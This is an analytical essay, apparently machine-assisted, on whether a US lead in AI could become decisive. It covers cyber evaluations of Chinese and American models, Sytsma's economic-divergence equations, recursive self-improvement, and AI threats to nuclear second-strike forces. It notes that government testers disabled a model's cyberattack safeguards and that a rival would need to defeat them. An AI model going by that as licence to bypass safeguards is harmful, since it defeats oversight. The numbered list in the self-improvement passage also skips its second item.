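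| Doubling time | Ratio for a 4-month lag | Ratio for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 89 days | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The last column shows why the speed of progress matters. A seven-month lead once meant that the leader's AI could do tasks twice as long as the follower's, and at the fastest rate it means tasks more than five times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, made a similar point in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Bostrom had expected a single project to pull far ahead mainly if AI improved within days or weeks. Kokotajlo answered that a gradual acceleration might be enough, because a lead of the same number of months would represent more and more progress. His argument assumes that the follower stays roughly the same number of months behind as progress speeds up, which may not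 hold if catching up speeds up too.

The ratio between the task lengths two models can handle does not measure their relative power. If a job takes an hour, a model that can do ten-hour tasks is not five times as useful as one that can do two-hour tasks, because both can do the job. If the job takes eight hours and cannot be divided, the better model may succeed where the other usually fails. METR's tasks also come largely from software work, with clear goals and no enemy. A country's total output from AI also depends on how many copies it can run, and therefore on its chips.

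The size of the American lead depends heavily on how it is measured, as tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 show. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government researchers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5, about 1.7 times as far. But when the researchers gave the models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

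Cheap models can also make up for some failures by trying again. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. That might be enough against a careless company, but the failed attempts could alert the defenders of a well-protected military network.

### How long the Mythos advantage lasted

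Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026, led other American companies' models for only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end.

The public release of GPT-5.5 did not give China the same capability, because that version had safeguards against cyberattacks, which the government testers had switched off for their evaluations. A Chinese military unit would have had to defeat those safeguards and risk OpenAI noticing.

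In June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That lag implied an open equivalent of Mythos between September and November. But AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

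Kimi K3's single success in July came about three months after Mythos appeared. By then, four publicly available closed models had completed the same attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the Chrome test, while the leading American models averaged 76, and suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. If the American models that Chinese companies can reach refuse to write attacks, those companies have few good examples to copy.

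GLM-5.3 came closer in the autumn. In October, Epoch estimated that it was six to seven months behind American models. Counting back from the date of that estimate leads roughly to the release of Mythos, but GLM-5.3 was already several weeks old, so counting from its own release would match it to slightly earlier American models. In November, 80,000 Hours thought no Chinese model had yet equalled Mythos but expected one to within months. On the public evidence, the American advantage in this field had therefore lasted at least half a year.

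A Chinese model could be dangerous without equaling Mythos. In late October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. Delivering fixes sooner would reduce the danger, but it would not stop a model that finds flaws before the developers do.

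## Whether an early lead grows or fades

A lag in months measures only the current gap between the two countries, which may grow or shrink. A lead can grow by bringing in money, data and better research tools, or fade as the follower copies and invests. Kokotajlo's argument that the same lag in months gives a larger advantage as progress speeds up is mainly about AI capability. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, also considers the rest of the economy. Sytsma asks when economic feedback would make a leader's early gains grow so fast that the follower could no longer restore the balance.

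### Four gaps and three equations

Sytsma imagines two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any job a person can. He measures the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work it does), hardware (the chips, data centres and power available to run it) and income per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are level, 0.1 is a lead of about 10 per cent, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

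Write Δx, Δz, Δh and Δy for the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income, and add a prime (′) for the change per year. Then:

Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
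| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a country improves its AI by using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

A country learns only from the AI it runs, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. The last term of the second equation applies only when the deployment gap grows larger than the hardware gap.

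The income gap also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. If investment responds quickly and both countries can borrow on the same terms, capital grows in step with productivity and the income gap is Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, the same advantage in AI produces a smaller income gap at first.

### When the gap closes

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, investment is fast and no head start remains. The first two equations then reduce to Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δz and Δz′ = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz.

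Suppose both gaps change at the same yearly rate, *g*. Then *g*·Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz and *g*·Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz, which together require (*g* − λx)(*g* − λz) = βρ. This equation has two solutions, and every possible lead is a mixture of the two patterns they describe. All leads fade only if both solutions are negative. The solutions add up to λx + λz, and their product is λx·λz − βρ. Two numbers are both negative when their sum is below zero and their product is above zero, so the gap closes if

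λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > βρ.

In words, the two self-feedbacks must sum to less than zero, and their product must exceed the product of the cross-feedbacks, β and ρ.

As an illustration, if λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.20 a year, half of a technology gap would disappear in about five years without cross-feedback. If β is 0.10 and ρ is 0.15, the lead still fades, because their product, 0.015, is smaller than the product of λx and λz, 0.028. But the slower part of the lead shrinks by only about 4.4 per cent a year, so halving it takes nearly 16 years.

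If both cross-feedbacks are raised to 0.20, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. But a lead can compound too slowly to matter strategically. Here the logarithmic gap expands by about 3.2 per cent a year, so a 10 per cent income lead that lay entirely along the growing pattern would reach only 20 per cent after 20 years and would take about 120 years to become a hundredfold gap.

If both cross-feedbacks were 0.50, the gap would grow by 33 per cent a year and the same 10 per cent lead would become a hundredfold lead in about 12 years. Sytsma concedes that these two numbers have no empirical precedent. His range of 0 to 1 allows for a lead that fades, one that takes a century to matter and one that overwhelms the follower within a few government terms.

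### Three routes to a runaway lead

**Self-improving AI.** If better AI speeds up AI research enough, λx becomes positive. A technology gap then widens by itself, even if the follower is just as good at putting AI to use.

Sytsma bases the upper limit for λx on estimates that AI software progress is now equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and that automating the research could make this progress three to six times faster. He assumes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of it as progress in technology generally, and supposes that a quarter of that advantage remains unavailable to the follower, which gives a limit of about 0.5. Past data provide some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess.

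The calculation also has a gap. A positive λx means the leader's logarithmic lead grows by more each year, which requires the speed-up in its research to keep increasing. If its research became four times faster and stayed at that speed, the logarithmic lead would grow by a constant amount each year.

**Learning from deployment.** A leader can also extend its lead if βρ exceeds λx·λz, even when its technology leaks steadily to the follower. For example, hospitals that use AI widely produce records of its mistakes, engineers use those records to improve it, and more hospitals then adopt it. This is an economic reason why the wide use that Ding emphasises can matter, but it applies only if use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it.

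**Reinvestment in hardware.** When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. With fast investment, the lead grows if βμ exceeds λx(λh + μ). The shortage slows both countries, but it can also preserve the lead if the follower can't afford to build as fast.

Sytsma matches the lowest value of μ to spending 0.3 per cent of national output a year on AI infrastructure, close to the share of world output spent on cloud computing in late 2025, and the highest value to 10 per cent, a wartime level. If λx stays at −0.14, λh is −0.20 and β is 0.50, the lead grows only when μ is above about 0.044, or roughly 4.4 per cent of output on that scale. On these illustrative numbers, spending 0.3 per cent would not produce a runaway lead even if β were 1.

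Slow investment delays the effect on income, which gives the follower longer to respond. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment does not block any of these routes, and the technology gap keeps widening.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the initial advantages faded. He then checked the long-run direction of each run and whether the leader became 100 times as rich as its rival within 20 years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

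| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. A longer head start had little effect on this share, because whether a gap grows depends on the feedbacks, but it made an extreme outcome more likely. In the remaining runs, about 28 per cent of the total, the lead was growing but did not reach a hundredfold in time, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

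These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not the odds of an AI lead becoming decisive. Five eighths of that range is above zero, and with his other ranges any positive value makes the gap grow, so about 62 per cent of the runs were bound to diverge. If he had excluded positive values, the lead would have faded in more than half of the runs.

That number also accounts for nearly all the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and 2 on learning from deployment alone. The 82 runs without self-improving AI were about 2 per cent of all runs. Learning from deployment rarely produced such a gap alone because wider use soon ran into hardware limits, after which reinvestment became the main driver. The gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold where AI improved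 itself, and usually longer where it did not.

The simulated head starts are also large. A typical one adds 0.5 a year to both the technology and deployment gaps, so each gap is 0.25 after six months. With fast investment, that makes the leader about 65 per cent richer before any feedback. Today's American lead in models has a far smaller effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

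### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond from the moment the leader became five times as rich. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs its supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

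Without self-improving AI, the strongest versions of the two policies prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93 per cent of cases for denial and 19 per cent for containment. With self-improving AI, the figures fell to 12 per cent for denial and less than 1 per cent for containment. Denial weakens the links between income, hardware and learning, but it does little about a technology gap that widens by itself.

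Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for self-improving AI, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. Without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal. Tripling the strength of denial raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent, with the follower beginning at the same point. These percentages are rough because there were only about 80 such runs.

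Denial resembles American chip controls, but in the simulations the follower uses it against the leader. If the United States were ahead, China would have to restrict American access to chips, although American companies already control most of the world's AI compute. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether American controls on China work. They do suggest that a country far behind would struggle to use the most effective policy.

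### What the model leaves out

Sytsma's most important simplification is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma measures deployment by adding the work of AI to the work of people, so the value of a lead in deployment depends on how much of the work AI does. Suppose AI does a tenth as much work as people in the leading country and a twentieth as much in the other. The leader uses twice as much AI per person, but has less than 5 per cent more total labour per person. If AI instead did ten times as much work as people in the leading country and five times as much in the other, the leader would have 83 per cent more. The feedback from deployment to income would therefore be weak while people did most of the work.

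He also considers a case in which AI replaces people imperfectly. A decisive economic advantage is still possible, but it would probably arrive at a different time and in a different form. The results then depend more on how much AI each country already uses.

The model's feedbacks also stay equally strong however wide the gap becomes. In reality, a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit might level off at a very large size. The inequality would still be serious, but it would be harder to call irreversible.

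Sytsma omits trade in goods, alliances and changes of government from his model, and he assumes that AI always does what its operators want. He does not claim that a much richer country could force a poorer one to obey, and he leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that economic growth alone might give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The country would not need to attack anyone or break any international norm.

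When economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects AGI and robots to change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. Suppose two blocs that do not trade have economies of 60 and 40 units, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size, starting at 6 per cent for the larger and 4 per cent for the smaller. After 15 years they would have 600 and 100 units, and the larger bloc's share of their combined output would have risen from 60 to 86 per cent.

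It is uncertain whether AI would greatly speed up economic growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to do so. After assessing nine counterarguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concluded that explosive growth seems plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. The effects of regulation and physical bottlenecks are among the unsettled questions.

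Trade makes it even harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else. If the United States has a quarter of the world economy and all other countries trade freely, they form a larger bloc that can outgrow it. So Davidson thinks the leader must first reach more than half of world output. He considers this possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial effort. The United States and its allies together already account for more than half.

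No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead. If economies were doubling every year or faster, dominance would be well worth a brief loss of output.

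He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Suppose American AI companies compete to advise German manufacturers on building robots. The factories, workers and first generation of robots would be in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and some customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. Americans might also object to becoming poorer to exclude other democracies.

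Davidson therefore thinks one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely attempt would come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try.

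In Sytsma's equations, limiting the spread of technology could turn a fading lead into a growing one. In the illustrative case where the lead faded, λx was −0.14, partly because technology leaked to the follower. If the leader reduced the leakage until λx was −0.05, the same lead would grow by about 2 per cent a year. Sytsma keeps λx fixed in each run, while Davidson treats it as something governments could change, though doing so would have drawbacks.

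A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrecy to become easier once AI does all the research, because few or no people will know the important secrets and a rival cannot place a human spy in a company staffed by AI. This could help protect research methods, but a German factory could still take apart a robot it had bought to learn how it works.

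A coalition might also hesitate to outgrow others because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Even an overwhelming lead might be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of technologies to discover and others would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would have a permanent advantage. But if each country could claim resources only in proportion to its share of world output, the race into space would only preserve dominance the leader already had.

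### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Self-improving AI accounts for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations, so it matters a great deal how much AI now contributes to AI research. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

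Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared research decisions made by people and by its models, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much compute AI coding uses rather than what it achieves, and the share started small. A rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent would be hundredfold.

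According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep directing the work, or AI improves itself without people. The company says it is in the second.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close the last of these futures is. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It begins when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

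(1) The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have improved roughly threefold each year and research effort has also roughly tripled, so the paper uses a return of 1.

They want to find how much extra research effort comes from a one-point rise in AI capability, as measured by Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

(3) Capability is estimated to rise by about 6.5 index points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

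Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, since one divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was close to zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a compound increase of about 9 per cent a point. An average of 15 per cent would have required them to become more than nine times as productive.

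The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added about 19 per cent, enough to pass the test.

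The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. If research effort is now growing much faster, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold would rise again. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but that the feedback is strengthening and could soon be strong enough to start one.

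Forecasts do not settle the timing either. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. Effective compute counts both chips and better algorithms. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without a self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas can still become harder to find when research is fully automated.

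A shortage of compute could also hold the process back. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Automated researchers might therefore produce ideas faster than the available chips would allow anyone to test them. This makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it increases the value of the American advantage in chips, because China could not make up for having fewer chips just by copying the automated researchers.

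The acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably speed up work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, before it transforms messier parts of the economy. Sytsma's income gap would then grow slowly even if research on algorithms advanced quickly. But a lead in cyberattacks could widen long before one country became much richer, because it is often easy to check whether an attack on a test system has worked.

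Governments may not notice when the feedback from AI self-improvement becomes strong enough for each improvement to lead to larger ones in later generations of AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places this threshold at the point where the strength of the feedback exceeds the rate at which further progress becomes harder. AI can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and fast progress can also have other causes, such as more spending on chips.

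American laboratories could clearly speed up without widening their lead over China, because Chinese companies could copy their results or automate their own research. A Chinese lag that kept growing in months while progress sped up would be better evidence of a widening gap. Current estimates of the lag differ by several months, so a widening gap would be hard to detect early.

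## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country that leads in AI, chips and income may still be unable to dictate to a rival that can destroy its cities. The rival can threaten to do so as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. To gain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, the leader would have to remove that capability, which makes nuclear deterrence the hardest test for the dominance doctrine.

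*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks among writers who worry that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by allowing an impenetrable missile defence. Aschenbrenner also imagines mouse-sized drones that would slip into enemy territory and sabotage the weapons there.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Now even a poor country with nuclear weapons can threaten a great power's cities without winning a battle. The American and South Korean economies together are about a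 thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet neither country has been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. North Korea is an imperfect test, because it could also devastate Seoul with ordinary missiles and has China as an ally. But it suggests that even an enormous economic lead would not let the United States conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed China.

### Finding hidden weapons

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better missiles and sensors were already making such attacks easier. In a summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. If each shot succeeded or failed independently,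 an attacker who wanted a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 and two in 2017.

Accurate weapons don't help an attacker who can't find the target, so nuclear powers put some of their missiles on submarines or trucks. AI could help an attacker most by searching for these missiles.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how a country with a large AI lead might find submarines. Satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake in some conditions, and satellite lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down if the sky is clear. The leader could launch large constellations of both kinds of satellite, then use underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites found. AI would combine this data with sonar, magnetic readings and intercepted signals.

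Missile submarines are hard to find because the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker would have to find all of an opponent's submarines at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could jam sensors, use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines in defended waters near home. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

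During parts of the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. These submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Their objection is reassuring for Washington but doesn't establish whether Chinese submarines are safe. Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, so an attacker has less ocean to search, but China can more easily sabotage the attacker's sensors.

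Missile trucks are probably easier to find than submarines, because the United States already collects more satellite images and signals than its analysts can study. AI could search this data for the trucks and narrow the area that American forces would need to bomb. Ten minutes after a satellite last detected it, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that spot. After half an hour it could be within 30 kilometres, an area nine times as large, though roads would limit where it could go. With more frequent sightings, the attacker would therefore need far fewer warheads.

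China could respond by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks, driving the real ones faster or, in a crisis, attacking satellites. Most of these measures are cheap and would not require China to match American AI. Moving at night or under cloud would be less useful, because radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud.

### How complete a first strike must be

Suppose China had 300 launchers and the United States could destroy each with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others. On average, three would survive. The chance that none survived would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

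| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

The United States would therefore need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per launcher to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of China's launchers. If China doubled the number of launchers, the United States would have to halve its failure rate to keep the same odds. Firing two missiles at every target would help if failures came from faulty missiles, but not if the United States had mistaken a decoy for a launcher, because both missiles would hit the decoy.

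China's arsenal is growing. In 2023, Lieber and Press (*US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*) expected it to double within a few years, from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700. They also cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. An attacker would have fewer targets than warheads to destroy, because one missile can carry several warheads and one submarine can carry several missiles.

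The survival calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which may be badly wrong. Suppose the American tracking system had a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance that a new kind of decoy would let 60 survive. Each launcher would still face a 99 per cent chance of destruction, and three would still survive on average, but the chance that none survived would be 95 per cent instead of 5. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the United States would face a catastrophe because 60 launchers would be ready to fire.

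A failure that affected all of China's missiles at once could help the attacker in the same way. If a cyberattack had a 90 per cent chance of stopping every launch order, the chance of no retaliation would rise from 5 per cent to above 90 per cent, even if American missiles were no more accurate. An attack on the command system would therefore help the attacker more than a small improvement in finding missile trucks.

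### Disrupting command systems

A country's nuclear command system detects attacks, connects leaders with their forces and transmits launch orders. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system.

A cyberattack would not destroy the weapons, so China could still retaliate unless the attacker destroyed them or overthrew the government before operators restored communications. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. China could also keep its most important systems off outside networks, use several kinds of software and send orders by more than one route.

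A government can also arrange in advance for its forces to retaliate without further orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that was meant to launch automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Where such arrangements exist, an attacker that cuts off the capital's communications might trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

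The attacker would also struggle to know whether its plan would work. Malware would probably need to stay inside the Chinese network for a long time, and China might think a first strike was about to begin if it discovered the malware. Testing the malware on the real network would carry the same risk. The United States could test it on a copy instead, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the United States knew about the real network, whose design is a closely guarded secret.

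Fearon thinks this problem affects the whole operation, because thousands of steps would have to work together on the first attempt. His argument is strong but incomplete. The United States could practise finding its own submarines and spend months checking whether it was tracking Chinese ones correctly, as it did with Soviet submarines. That would give a president good evidence about the tracking, but he or she would still have to trust that the tracking, the missiles and the cyberattack would all work within the same few minutes.

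### Missile defence

Missile defences would make a first strike easier by intercepting warheads from the launchers it missed. If three launchers survived on average and each fired a missile with one warhead, interceptors that stopped each warhead with 90 per cent probability would raise the chance that none reached the United States from 5 to 74 per cent. If each missile carried three warheads, the chance would rise to only about 44 per cent.

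These missiles travel at around 20 times the speed of sound and take less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI could help predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys. But developers would have to train it on data about Chinese decoys, which China would hide or falsify. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

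Pimpale thinks AI could remove this cost problem by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender cannot keep up. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and adding missiles would become the losing strategy. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with the satellites to find submarines and trucks.

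This is the strongest argument for how an AI lead could defeat deterrence, because it depends on cheaper production instead of an unknown invention. But Pimpale's figures do not quite support it. The example requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, while he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

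Even a tenfold cost cut would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. At the two launch companies he examines, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production and parts. He gives the example of an instrument that helps satellites find their orientation, which can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

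China could also avoid the interceptors by using hypersonic missiles that change course, or underwater drones that approach a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because of American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate government might smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance.

Large constellations and missile defences also take years to build, and China would see the work under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a country to be far ahead in AI, since a rival only slightly behind could use its own AI to respond. Today's lead of several months would be enough only if AI sped up manufacturing as well as research, and did so faster than China could build decoys. The greater danger would be a breakthrough that China could not see, such as a program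 that could suddenly interpret data the United States already collected. But using it to threaten China would reveal it, as with a secret cyber weapon.

### How fear of a first strike could cause a war

Fearon doubts that many leaders would deliberately gamble on a first strike. He is more worried that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

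If China wrongly concluded that American AI could find most Chinese launchers, it might put more missiles on alert, let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, or launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Each step would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. If warning systems produced one convincing false alarm every ten years, and officials caught 99 per cent of them, the risk of a mistaken launch would be 0.1 per cent a year. If officials had less time and caught only 90 per cent, the risk would be 1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. These numbers are hypothetical, but the risk could rise just as sharply whether or not the United States had this capability.

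Weaker nuclear states would have more to fear. Lieber and Press concede that the strongest countries should still be able to protect their arsenals, but they expect smaller ones to struggle. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes a concern that such states might "go early and go massively" in a war because they expected to lose their weapons otherwise. China's growing arsenal should put it under less of this pressure than North Korea, though Beijing might not feel secure while American AI was improving quickly.

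The United States therefore has a reason not to exaggerate what AI can do. If American officials claim that AI will make rivals helpless, they add nothing to the country's military capability, but they could persuade China to allow less time for deciding whether to launch its nuclear weapons.

### A limited war over Taiwan

An AI lead could matter a great deal in a war where neither side tried to destroy the other. Fearon thinks it could help a country seize or defend territory that its opponent did not consider vital. Better AI could find ships and missile batteries faster, and a country with an advantage in cyberattack could disable its enemy's communications at the start of the war. If China had that advantage, it could hit American bases in the western Pacific, which its missiles already threaten, before American forces could respond.

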